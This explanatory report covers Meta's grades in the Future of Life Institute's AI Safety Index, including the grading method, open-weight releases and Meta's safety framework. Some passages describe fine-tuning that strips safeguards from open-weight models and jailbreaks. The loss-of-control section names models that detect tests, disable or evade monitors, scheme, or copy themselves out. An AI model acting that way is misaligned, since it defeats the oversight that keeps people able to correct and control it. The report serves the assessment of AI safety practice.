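# Meta's grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

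## How does the AI Safety Index grade companies, and what did Meta score?

The AI Safety Index is a report card in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety, from A to F. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published four editions (2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Llama AI models, appears in all four. It came last with an F in the first edition, received a D in each of the next two, and rose to a D+ and fourth place in July 2026.

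The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has strong views on the companies it grades. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future", and in October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Meta is investing in superintelligence research. It also released its Llama models with open weights, meaning it published the trained parameters so that anyone could run and modify the models. By July 2026, Meta's newest model was Muse Spark 1.1 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026).

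### From evidence to letter grade

The index divides safety into six domains, which reviewers grade separately:

- Risk assessment: whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- Current harms: how the models perform on safety benchmarks, and how well their safeguards hold up.
- Safety frameworks: a company's published rules for which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions.
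- Existential safety: plans and research for keeping AI that matches or exceeds humans under control.
- Governance and accountability: company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing: openness about models, risks and incidents, and public messaging.

Each domain has several indicators, which are single items of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models.

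Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) choose the indicators and companies for the *AI Safety Index*. For the Winter 2025 edition, they collected company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports up to November 8, 2025, and sent each company a 34-question survey. They sorted the material into grading sheets by company, which reviewers received on November 10 and had until November 20 to grade. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in only the domains that matched their expertise, and could add a short justification.

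The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks reviewers to grade companies against an absolute standard rather than rank them against each other. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) included a rubric for each domain. In risk assessment, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, a D meant assessments too weak to gauge the level of risk, and an F meant the company had not seriously engaged. Other features of the 2024 sheets were less consistent with an absolute standard. FLI colored some cells to mark the best and worst performers, and told reviewers that it would add a small bonus for the two smaller firms, xAI and Zhipu AI. It later dropped the bonus, which would not have changed the ranking.

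Indicators have no fixed weights. A reviewer who thinks that one indicator matters more than all the others in a domain can grade accordingly. FLI then converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, with plus and minus grades about a third of a point away. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. For Meta in Winter 2025, the sum was:

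(1.18 + 1.33 + 1.62 + 0.33 + 1.28 + 0.85) ÷ 6 = 6.59 ÷ 6 = 1.10

Each domain has equal weight, so in that edition the ten indicators for information sharing together counted as much as the four for existential safety.

FLI refers to the US system for "grade boundaries" but does not say how it rounds an averaged score to a letter. The published scores and letters suggest that it rounds down, giving each company the highest letter whose value its score has reached. In Winter 2025, Google DeepMind's 2.68 for risk assessment became a C+, although a B- is worth 2.7. Alibaba Cloud's overall 0.98 became a D-, and Meta's 1.28 for governance became a D rather than a D+. However, some letters differ between parts of the same report. In the Summer 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, DeepSeek's 0.85 for current harms is a D in the scorecard but a D- in the detailed findings. Rounding down would make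 it a D-. In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI's overall 2.28 is a C in the scorecard and on the index's website but a C+ in the running text. Rounding down would make it a C.

### Meta's grades in the four editions

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | F | D | D | D+ |
| Overall score | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Rank | 6th of 6 | 5th of 7 | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |
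| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D- | D | D+ |
| Information sharing (in 2024, "Transparency & Communication") | F | D | D- | D+ |

If FLI does round down, two of Meta's overall grades were close to a cutoff. In 2024 Meta scored 0.65, which was 0.05 short of a D-. (Its six domain scores that year average 0.67, and FLI does not explain the difference, but 0.67 would still be an F.) In Summer 2026 Meta was 0.02 above the 1.3 cutoff for a D+. The scores are therefore a better guide to change than the letters. Meta's score rose by 0.41 in the second edition, 0.04 in the third, and 0.22 in the fourth and latest.

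Meta's rank is even less informative. In Winter 2025, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other, and Meta, in sixth, was 0.07 points behind xAI in fourth. By Summer 2026, xAI had dropped to 0.65 and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to 0.88, so Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10. Its actual score was still 0.69 points below that of Google DeepMind, in third.

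### How reliable are the grades?

The index depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged in its Summer 2025 report that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor implementation. A low mark for Meta may mean that it tested little, disclosed little, or both. Scores may also be too high, because FLI cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. The index omits some important practices, such as spending on security to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on their pledges to the US government, also identifies a lack of insight into internal practices as a limit of earlier scorecards of AI companies.

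More disclosure would only partly help, because the tests are immature. In the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024), safety engineering specialist John McDermid said the first edition's low grades did not surprise him, because the models are very complex and companies' frameworks emphasize testing after development over designing for safety from the start. He called for a stronger "science of evaluation." Until that exists, reviewers are partly grading companies on how thoroughly they run tests whose value is uncertain.

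#### Who chooses the reviewers

FLI selects the reviewers. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, invited the seven who served in 2024, and they volunteered their time. According to the web page for FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2024), the selection favored academia over industry to reduce conflicts of interest. The panel had six members in Summer 2025, eight in Winter 2025 and seven in Summer 2026. Four people have served on all four panels: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI researchers David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organization that advocates AI regulation.

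This approach limits the companies' influence, but the panel is not neutral on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A generally strict panel would lower every company's grade, so it would affect the letter grades more than the ranking. The bigger problem for Meta is questions on which its values differ from the panel's, such as whether to publish model weights.

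Mistral, a French company that also releases open-weight models and came last in Summer 2026, made a similar complaint to Axios, saying that the index penalizes open-source efforts. The complaint has some merit. Reviewers in both 2024 and Summer 2025 criticized Meta for publishing its weights, because malicious users can strip out the safeguards. But in Summer 2025 the panel also gave Meta credit for the privacy that people gain by running a model on their own machines. Openness also does not explain all of Mistral's low marks, since the company had no published safety framework and performed poorly on safety benchmarks.

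FLI's own agenda affects the scoring more directly in the information sharing domain. Since Winter 2025, two of its ten indicators have covered whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed FLI's statement on superintelligence. Because reviewers set their own weights, nobody outside the panel can tell how much either one lowered Meta's grade.

#### Changes between editions

FLI keeps revising the index, which complicates comparisons over time. It used 42 indicators in 2024, 33 in Summer 2025, 35 in Winter 2025 and 37 in Summer 2026. The largest revision came between the first two editions, which is also when Meta's score rose most. Two domains accounted for nearly all of that rise. Meta's score for safety frameworks went from 0.35 to 1.50, which reflected a real change, since the company had published a framework in the meantime. Its score in the domain that became information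 sharing went from zero to 1.00, but FLI had largely rebuilt that domain. The Summer 2025 version dropped lobbying and testimony to policymakers and added items such as whether companies publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a deployed model.

FLI moved lobbying to the governance category in Summer 2025 and back to information sharing in Winter 2025. Between those two editions, Meta's governance score rose from 0.85 to 1.28, while its information sharing score fell from 1.00 to 0.85. Reviewers held Meta's lobbying against it both times, so some of the rise in its governance score may only reflect that FLI no longer counted lobbying there.

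The last two editions are easier to compare because FLI kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two, on major safety incidents and military use of AI. Both are in the current harms domain, where Meta's grade fell from a D+ to a D-. One reviewer called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding, the sort of evidence that benchmark scores do not capture. FLI warned that even with the new indicators, the domain probably understates the extent of harm.

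#### What readers cannot check

FLI publishes its grading sheets and selected reviewer comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can inspect the evidence but can't trace how it led to a grade. A domain score of 1.0 might come from three reviewers who all gave a D, or from three who gave a C, a D and an F. One reviewer can change a company's overall grade when the panel is small and the score is near a grade cutoff. In Winter 2025, FLI required only three grades per domain. If five reviewers graded a domain in Summer 2026, one of them marking Meta a full letter lower would have reduced its overall score from 1.32 to 1.29 and its grade from a D+ to a D.

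*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts its own "depth over breadth" approach with comprehensive projects like FLI's index. It covers only safety frameworks, but gives detailed reasons for the score on each criterion so that outsiders can replicate the ratings. FLI's index covers far more of what a company does, but leaves more to each reviewer's discretion. FLI concedes that flexible weighting may introduce inconsistencies, and advises readers to treat the results as "one input among many."

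#### Meta's place in the Winter 2025 edition

The index focuses mainly on companies with frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. For Winter 2025, FLI drew its list from a public leaderboard of the ten best-performing models and judged that Meta no longer had a frontier model. It kept Meta "for one additional iteration" because the company was still investing in superintelligence research. In its account of the selection, FLI named the flagship model it evaluated for each of the other seven companies, but none for Meta.

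The D from that edition is therefore hard to interpret as a grade for a current frontier model. Weaker models may also pose less danger, which would make gaps in testing less serious, but Meta's ambitions gave reviewers reason to look at its plans as well as its products. In Summer 2026, FLI made the same exception for DeepSeek but not for Meta.

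## Why did reviewers mark down Meta's risk testing and its plans for advanced AI?

Reviewers gave Meta low grades for risk testing mainly because it published little about how it tested its models. They also objected to its release of model weights, and they found no plan for controlling the superintelligence it wants to build.

Meta got an F for existential safety, but every company did badly in that domain. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Meta was 0.89 points behind Anthropic, the leader, on existential safety, its smallest gap in any of the six domains. In risk assessment the gap was 2.00 points. Matching Anthropic on existential safety would have left Meta's overall grade at a D, while matching it on risk assessment would have raised Meta's overall score from 1.10 to 1.43, a D+.

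### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Meta did some substantial testing in 2024. For Llama 3.1 405B, its flagship model that year, it ran two human uplift trials, which measure how much a model increases people's ability to do something harmful. The Future of Life Institute summarized both for its reviewers:

- Cyberattacks: 62 internal volunteers (31 experts and 31 novices) attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a second with the model as well.
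- Chemical and biological weapons: pairs of people with low or moderate skills had six hours to plan the main stages of an attack. Meta randomly assigned them to work with or without the model, and domain experts evaluated the final plans.

The second design is stronger because it used random assignment. In the cyber trial, volunteers always got the model for the second challenge, so practice could also have improved their results. FLI's summary describes the trials' designs but not their results. Few competitors had done as much. Anthropic's biology trial had 30 participants, and Google DeepMind had run trials on persuasion but none on uplift.

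FLI also cautioned that the descriptions of Meta's trials did not mention removing the model's safeguards, which would be critical for a model with open weights. If a model refuses to help plan an attack, trial participants who have it may do no better than those who don't, even if the model is capable of helping. That result would be fairly reassuring for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where attackers meet the same refusals. But attackers who can download the weights can remove the refusals first, so a trial needs to measure what the model can do without them.

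FLI's note is about what Meta reported, so it doesn't establish that Meta left the safeguards on. Meta did run CyberSecEval 3, its set of cybersecurity tests, on a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests.

The clearer gap was that FLI found no tests of whether Llama 3.1 could operate autonomously, scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) or manipulate people, all of which Google DeepMind had tested for. On outside testing, Meta said that internal and external experts had helped it classify risks and probe for weaknesses, whereas Anthropic had given government institutes in the UK and US access to a model before release. Meta scored 1.50, a D+, for risk assessment.

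#### Fewer details about Llama 4

Meta's grade fell to a D in the next edition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as reporting substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It advised Meta to do more risk assessment and publish the evaluations in its upcoming model cards, the documents that describe a model and its testing.

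The evidence for the Winter 2025 edition shows that Meta had disclosed little about Llama 4. Meta said in the model card that it had used expert-designed tests to check whether the model could help malicious actors carry out chemical or biological attacks, but FLI found no information on the tests' methods or scope. Meta gave somewhat more detail on cybersecurity, saying it had tested whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks, find and exploit vulnerabilities, and automate harmful workflows, using challenges based on an analysis of possible threats.

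FLI found no mention of tests for scheming or for autonomous AI research, in which a model does the work of AI developers. It also found no description of how Meta tried to draw out Llama 4's full capabilities, or of outside testing before release. These details affect how much a reassuring result can be trusted. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few attempts or no tools.

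Meta scored 1.18, the same as xAI, although xAI had named its benchmarks and reported quantitative results. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each scored 1.00, though FLI found no evidence for either company on any of the domain's six indicators. Reviewers may have given those two some credit for Chinese regulation, but Meta still scored only 0.18 points higher despite having published some material.

#### Bug bounties and the 2026 models

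Meta also pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI products, but for years its bug bounty program covered only some of the problems relevant to the index. In Winter 2025 it offered $500 to $30,000 for privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract a model's training data. FLI was more interested in flaws in a model's behavior, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI, Google and xAI also excluded jailbreaks from their ongoing programs, while Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that worked broadly against its protections on biological weapons.

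Meta has since widened its risk testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks among the company's improvements. It also reports that Meta ran more internal and external evaluations, but none for manipulation, a gap reviewers had criticized in 2024. Meta's risk assessment grade rose to a D+, and FLI placed it "a step behind" the three leaders.

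Meta was doing less human uplift testing than in 2024. FLI found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model it assessed, which one reviewer called "a big threat vector." Tests without human participants can measure what a model knows, but they show less directly whether a novice could use that knowledge to cause harm. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, either. More testing by Meta therefore addresses the complaint about missing evidence better than the complaint that outsiders cannot check the evidence.

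### Current harms and the dispute over open weights

Meta's benchmark results do not fully explain its low grades for current harms, such as its D in 2024. That year, Llama 3.1 came last of the four models with results on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that violate regulations or company policies. It refused 59% of them, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Llama was fairly good at resisting jailbreaks. In one test it had 10 violations, against 8 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16 for Claude and 67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In another, 1.9% of attempts to jailbreak it succeeded, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4o.

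In Winter 2025, FLI used four sets of benchmarks. Meta's model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked in the middle on three and tied for last on TrustLLM, where the scores were very close.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 4 Maverick | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | Resistance to producing harmful or discriminatory answers | 0.91 | 0.98 (GPT-5) | 0.84 (Grok-4) |
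| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Refusal of requests that violate rules | 0.71 | 0.93 (GPT-5) | 0.40 (Grok-4) |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | Truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness | 0.60 | 0.64 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.60 (Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5) |
| Center for AI Safety benchmarks (lower is better) | Honesty, resistance to misuse, and harmful behavior | 65.1 | 38.8 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 71.3 (Qwen3-Max) |

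Llama 4's results varied widely across the individual Center for AI Safety benchmarks. It had the worst result of the eight models on a test of whether pressure can make a model lie. It got the worst possible score on a test of refusing hazardous virology questions, as did Google's model and those of all three Chinese companies. But it had the best result of the eight at avoiding wanton harm in text-based adventure games. One reviewer advised taking such benchmarks "with a grain of salt," because they are narrow and companies sometimes game them.

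The domain also covers watermarks, which help people identify AI-generated content. In Winter 2025, FLI found no watermarks in text from Meta's models, although Meta labeled realistic images made with its AI assistant and put invisible watermarks in them. On privacy, Meta trained its models on public posts and other information people shared on its products. Its competitors also trained on user data by default, with some exceptions for business customers.

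#### How users can remove safeguards

Benchmarks measure a model as its developer released it. Users can change an open-weight model afterwards, so its safety scores may no longer apply.

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes largely from training, and the results of that training are stored in its weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. To remove the safeguards, a user can fine-tune the model on examples in which it answers harmful requests. The model is then less likely to refuse but keeps much of its knowledge and skill. This takes far less computing power than building a comparable model from scratch.

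Companies that keep their weights private can still let customers fine-tune a model, but only on the company's platform, where its safety filters stay on. These companies can also block a user or fix a problem for everyone at once, which is impossible with copies that people have already downloaded.

In Summer 2025, FLI recommended that Meta invest in tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning protections that are hard to remove by fine-tuning. It found none for Llama 4 in Winter 2025.

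FLI also found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the smaller open-weight models from OpenAI and Google, but it distinguished those companies from Meta because they kept their frontier models private. That distinction is shaky, because FLI called Llama 4 Maverick a frontier model in this part of the report although it judged elsewhere that Meta no longer had one. A weaker open model helps attackers less than a stronger one would, regardless of what its developer's other models can do.

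DeepSeek had also released its flagship model's weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, but it scored 1.67 for current harms, above Meta's 1.33, so open weights alone do not explain Meta's grade either.

#### Meta's case for open release

Meta argues that openness makes AI safer. In his 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward," chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open models carry less risk of unintentional harm because they are more transparent and many people can examine them. He applied this argument even to "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios." He also argued that open release keeps power from becoming too concentrated. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta adds that releasing models lets outside experts assess them.

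These arguments only partly answer the reviewers. Outside scrutiny can reveal flaws that Meta missed, but it does not stop someone from deliberately removing the safeguards. Both could be right, since Meta is mostly addressing accidents while the reviewers are mostly addressing misuse. Whether it is wise to release a model depends on how much harm it could enable without safeguards. Meta's uplift trials could help estimate that harm, which makes the lack of detail about Llama 4 more serious.

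In 2024, FLI reported that some reviewers accepted part of Meta's argument. They thought Meta's approach might reduce some risks from concentrated power and from "value lock-in," in which one set of values becomes permanently entrenched. Meta still scored only 0.17 in the domain where they made this point.

The index counts open weights both for and against Meta. In the current harms category, it treats them as a risk to safeguards but a benefit to privacy. In the existential safety category, it credits them with supporting outside safety research, because researchers can study the model directly. Two reviewers in Winter 2025 questioned that credit and suggested that releasing the weights of frontier models might do more harm than good. FLI advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights.

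By then Meta had signaled a change. In version 1.1 of its framework, dated July 14, 2025, it still said it was committed to open release, but on July 30 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." FLI described this as a shift, though the statement left Meta free to decide case by case.

Meta's fall to a D- in Summer 2026 seems to have had more to do with its products than with open weights. A reviewer cited the company's record on child safety and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. FLI also noted that Meta, like several competitors, had reversed its ban on military uses of its AI, but reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

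### No plan for controlling superintelligence

For existential safety, FLI wants companies to show that they could detect a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and reliably keep it under human control. It also wants them to say when they would stop development, how they would prevent insiders from using superintelligence to seize political power, and how they would share the benefits if AI replaced human workers.

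In 2024, Meta aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence, but had not defined the term or published a strategy for controlling such systems. Its material on "responsible AI" covered current systems. FLI found 21 publications on responsible AI and integrity, many of which dealt with problems in Meta's existing products and services.

In the same July 2025 letter in which he promised more care over open source, Zuckerberg set out a vision of "personal superintelligence" for everyone. This made Meta's lack of a plan harder to excuse, because FLI holds that a company's safety strategy should become more sophisticated as its ambitions grow. FLI says companies without a credible plan can instead make clear that they do not intend to build such systems, but Meta has committed itself to building them.

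In Winter 2025, FLI concluded that Meta had "started to engage with the topic," citing the letter, the 2024 essay and the Frontier AI Framework. It still found no existential safety strategy and no public plan for monitoring and controlling misaligned models inside the company. FLI counted six relevant research publications from Meta, compared with 34 from Anthropic, 30 from Google DeepMind and 19 from OpenAI. FLI had acknowledged in 2024 that such counts are a crude measure, but reviewers also saw no evidence that Meta was investing more than minimally in safety research. Meta scored 0.33.

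Many of these gaps were common to the whole industry. FLI found that no company had published numerical limits on the risk of losing control of its AI. Nor had Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an explicit strategy for keeping AGI aligned or under control. On internal monitoring, Google DeepMind had an early sketch of a plan, and FLI found no public plan from the other two. The three leaders scored higher largely because they published more safety research and had outlined how they would manage the risks of frontier models. Even so, none of them has received more than a D+ in this domain:

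| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Meta | F | F | F | F |

In Summer 2026, reviewers welcomed Meta's growing engagement with the risks of frontier AI, and FLI listed the new loss-of-control provisions in Meta's framework among the industry's constructive efforts. But panelists judged such efforts "entirely inadequate," and Meta received another F.

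The reviewers also doubted the methods the leading companies rely on. One argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, cannot be the main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention." A developer might discover that a model is scheming and still have no reliable way to stop it. Meta could probably earn a better grade by publishing more research like that of the leading companies, but those companies' grades suggest that it would still get no higher than a D+.

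## How was Meta's Frontier AI Framework judged?

Reviewers thought Meta had a good method for identifying catastrophic risks but weak rules for acting on them. Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from an F in 2024 to a D+ in both 2025 editions and then a C- in Summer 2026, its best grade in any domain. By then Meta had rewritten its framework and dropped an explicit promise to stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level.

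### From a pledge to a framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Meta had not published one when reviewers graded it later that year, and it scored 0.35, an F.

Meta released its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such a framework by December 2025, so having one no longer set Meta apart from most of its US competitors.

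The Future of Life Institute dates version 1.1 of the framework to July 14, 2025. Meta seems to have changed little in it. Meta (2025) still called the document the "first iteration," and the change log Meta published in 2026 lists no version between the February 2025 version and version 2. The small rise in Meta's score between the index's two 2025 editions, from 1.50 to 1.62, may therefore be due more to the larger review panel than to the revision.

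### How the framework worked

Meta started from catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked backward, whereas most companies start from a dangerous capability and ask what to do if a model has it. Meta named three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. For each outcome, it described one or two threat scenarios, which are ways someone could use a model to help cause it, and then listed the capabilities a model would need.

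Meta included a risk only if it passed four tests:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can already cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or could not feasibly repair it.

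Meta would first check whether a model had the necessary capabilities. If it didn't, Meta would continue training and monitoring it. If it did, Meta would run more demanding tests, which could include uplift studies, and assign the model to one of three levels.

| Level | What the model does | What Meta promised |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift toward a threat scenario | Release, with precautions that depend on the test results and type of release |
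| High | Gives significant uplift, but does not enable anyone to carry out a full scenario | Do not release; limit access to a core research team and reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned use | Stop development; limit access to a small number of experts |

#### An example: automated scams

One of the cybersecurity outcomes in Meta's framework was widespread economic damage from long-running scams, in which criminals gain victims' trust before taking their money. In the threat scenario, AI automates the whole scam for much less than criminal services charge on the black market. To do this, a model would need to plan many steps ahead and operate websites and other software without help.

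A model that made scam messages slightly more convincing would be moderate risk, and Meta could release it. A model that made key parts of the scheme much easier but could not run all of it would be high risk, and Meta would keep it internal until mitigations lowered the risk. A model would be critical risk if it could run the whole scheme, the scenario would not happen without it, and Meta had no adequate mitigation.

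Even then, Meta would pause development, not necessarily for good, and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If, for example, it found that criminals still could not create enough fake accounts to reach victims on a large scale, it would add that step to the framework as a new threat scenario and retest the model. The model's risk level could then drop to high.

This procedure makes some sense, because completing one part of a plot does not guarantee a catastrophe. But it let Meta revise the threshold after a model had crossed it, when the company would have a strong commercial reason to find another barrier.

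### What reviewers praised and faulted in 2025

The index assesses frameworks on how companies identify, analyze and treat risks, and how they govern that process. In Winter 2025, Meta came fourth of eight companies in this domain. Its score of 1.62 was 0.08 short of a C- and well behind the three leaders, which scored between 2.45 and 2.65.

Reviewers liked Meta's outcome-based thresholds, which no other company had, and its relatively clear account of how a model could lead to disaster. Meta published short descriptions of its risk scenarios but withheld the detailed steps for security reasons. The Future of Life Institute noted that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not list their risk scenarios.

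The reviewers' criticisms were mostly about what happened after Meta had identified a risk.

Meta's framework was narrow, covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI also tracked AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation and had begun to explore misalignment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which FLI used as a reference point, also requires signatories to consider loss of control and harmful manipulation. Meta said it would account for deception that could distort its tests and for automated AI research that could make a model more capable, but it did not treat either as a catastrophic risk in itself.

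FLI wants companies to specify, for each warning sign, how effective safeguards must be once a model reaches that level of danger. Meta's framework described warning signs but set no such standard for safeguards. It gave only examples of possible measures, such as filtering misuse, blocking access from certain places and releasing a model in stages. An outsider could not tell how well a filter had to work before Meta would reclassify a high-risk model as moderate-risk.

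Meta argued that the science of evaluation was too immature for definitive numerical measures of uplift, and left the judgment to experts and senior managers. That is a reasonable argument against false precision, but Meta could still have said what evidence would be enough. Numerical limits would not have been enough on their own. xAI set some, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, but reviewers criticized it for not connecting them to specific safeguards or decisions.

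Meta said that "a leadership team" would approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards, but did not say who would be on it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made these decisions, and the board oversaw them. FLI also found no mention of internal or external audits in Meta's framework. Audits matter more when a company relies on expert judgment, because nobody outside the process can otherwise check whether it applied its rules consistently.

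#### SaferAI's role

SaferAI, a nonprofit research organization, publishes its own ratings of how AI companies manage risk. The index's grades are separate from these ratings but draw on SaferAI's work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used SaferAI's analysis of the companies' frameworks as the evidence for this domain in Summer 2025, and FLI's Winter 2025 grading sheet still followed SaferAI's categories. If SaferAI and the FLI panel find the same weakness in Meta's framework, their agreement is therefore less informative than if they had worked separately. A SaferAI score also cannot simply stand in for Meta's D+, which reflects the panel's own weighting of the evidence.

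### Was the bar for action too high?

The reviewers' objection that Meta set its trigger too high is mainly about the phrase "uniquely enable." Under Meta's strict definition of the phrase, a model was critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model."

Meta's approach is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already do something with other tools, withholding a model prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Meta argued that judging a model by its capabilities alone would exaggerate the danger and hold back useful models.

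Marginal risk is worth measuring, but "uniquely enable" is a poor test of it. If a model raised the chance of a successful biological attack from 1% to 5%, it would add a great deal of risk, but it would not be critical because the attack could also have happened without it. If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could cite the other's model to conclude that its own was not essential.

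However, Meta also promised to act on models below its critical threshold. If a model gave significant uplift, Meta would not release it and would reduce the risk to moderate. The biological example above could therefore have kept a model from release, though it would not have stopped development. The reviewers' criticism is strong against Meta's threshold for stopping development, but weaker against its threshold for adding safeguards.

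Even the high level had a problem with what Meta compared its models to. In Meta's definition of an uplift study, the comparison group could use existing resources, including "existing AI models." Each model in a series could therefore add a little to the one before without giving significant uplift, even as the total danger grew. Open releases would make this worse, because each model Meta published would become an existing resource that anyone could use.

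*meta frontier ai framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the threshold for the cybersecurity outcomes "very high." In one scenario, a model had to break into a fully patched corporate network protected by state-of-the-art security. A model that could break into only the many networks with ordinary defenses would not have qualified, although it could have caused enormous damage.

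It was also unclear whether the framework applied to any of Meta's models. In its list of definitions, Meta defined "frontier AI" as models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the introduction also included models that matched them. Under either definition, a company that had fallen behind, as FLI thought Meta had by late 2025, could have a framework that covered none of its current models.

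### The 2026 rewrite

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, is version 2 of the same document under a new name. It addresses several of these objections:

- The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being a material factor in it. The model no longer has to be essential.
- The test for a net new risk now compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. Earlier AI models therefore no longer make a danger look old, although Meta's definition of an uplift study still includes them in the comparison.
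- The network in the cybersecurity scenario now has only typical security for an environment of its kind.
- The framework covers models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and those likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models, even if competitors are ahead.
- The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk make the main decisions.

Meta also promised to publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier release, explaining its tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. Meta is to test models for risks before it adds safeguards. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it must also consider attackers who can retrain the model. This responds to the concern that users can strip safeguards from open-weight models.

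#### Loss of control

The largest addition is a section on loss of control, which Meta defines as humans losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain it. Meta focuses on testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterward, rather than trying to predict every disaster that loss of control might cause. Many of those disasters could happen only if both safeguards failed.

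A model could defeat testing by detecting the test and changing its behavior. AI development could also outpace Meta's testers. Monitoring could fail if a model disabled the monitors or learned to hide misbehavior from them.

Meta checks for these dangers in two stages. It starts with fairly simple tests, such as whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that take a professional at least two hours, or pursue a side task while doing its main task well. A model that passes any of these tests moves on to harder ones, such as whether it can do the research work of a senior engineer at Meta or evade monitoring without detection.

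Some important risks are still outside the formal thresholds, including a model copying itself out of the company's control and people gradually becoming too dependent on AI to oversee it. Meta lists both as subjects for further research and considers the available tests for them too immature.

#### Why the grade was still only a C-

In Summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers credited Meta with "strong threat modeling" but found the framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also said that it narrowed the range of risks it covered, did not disclose thresholds and gave the board no power over deployment.

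The criticism about thresholds is only partly right, because Meta did publish some numbers. For example, for two of its cybersecurity outcomes, it treats a model as moderate risk or lower if the model scores below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each challenge. A model that reaches 75% in any category counts as high risk until it has gone through harder tests.

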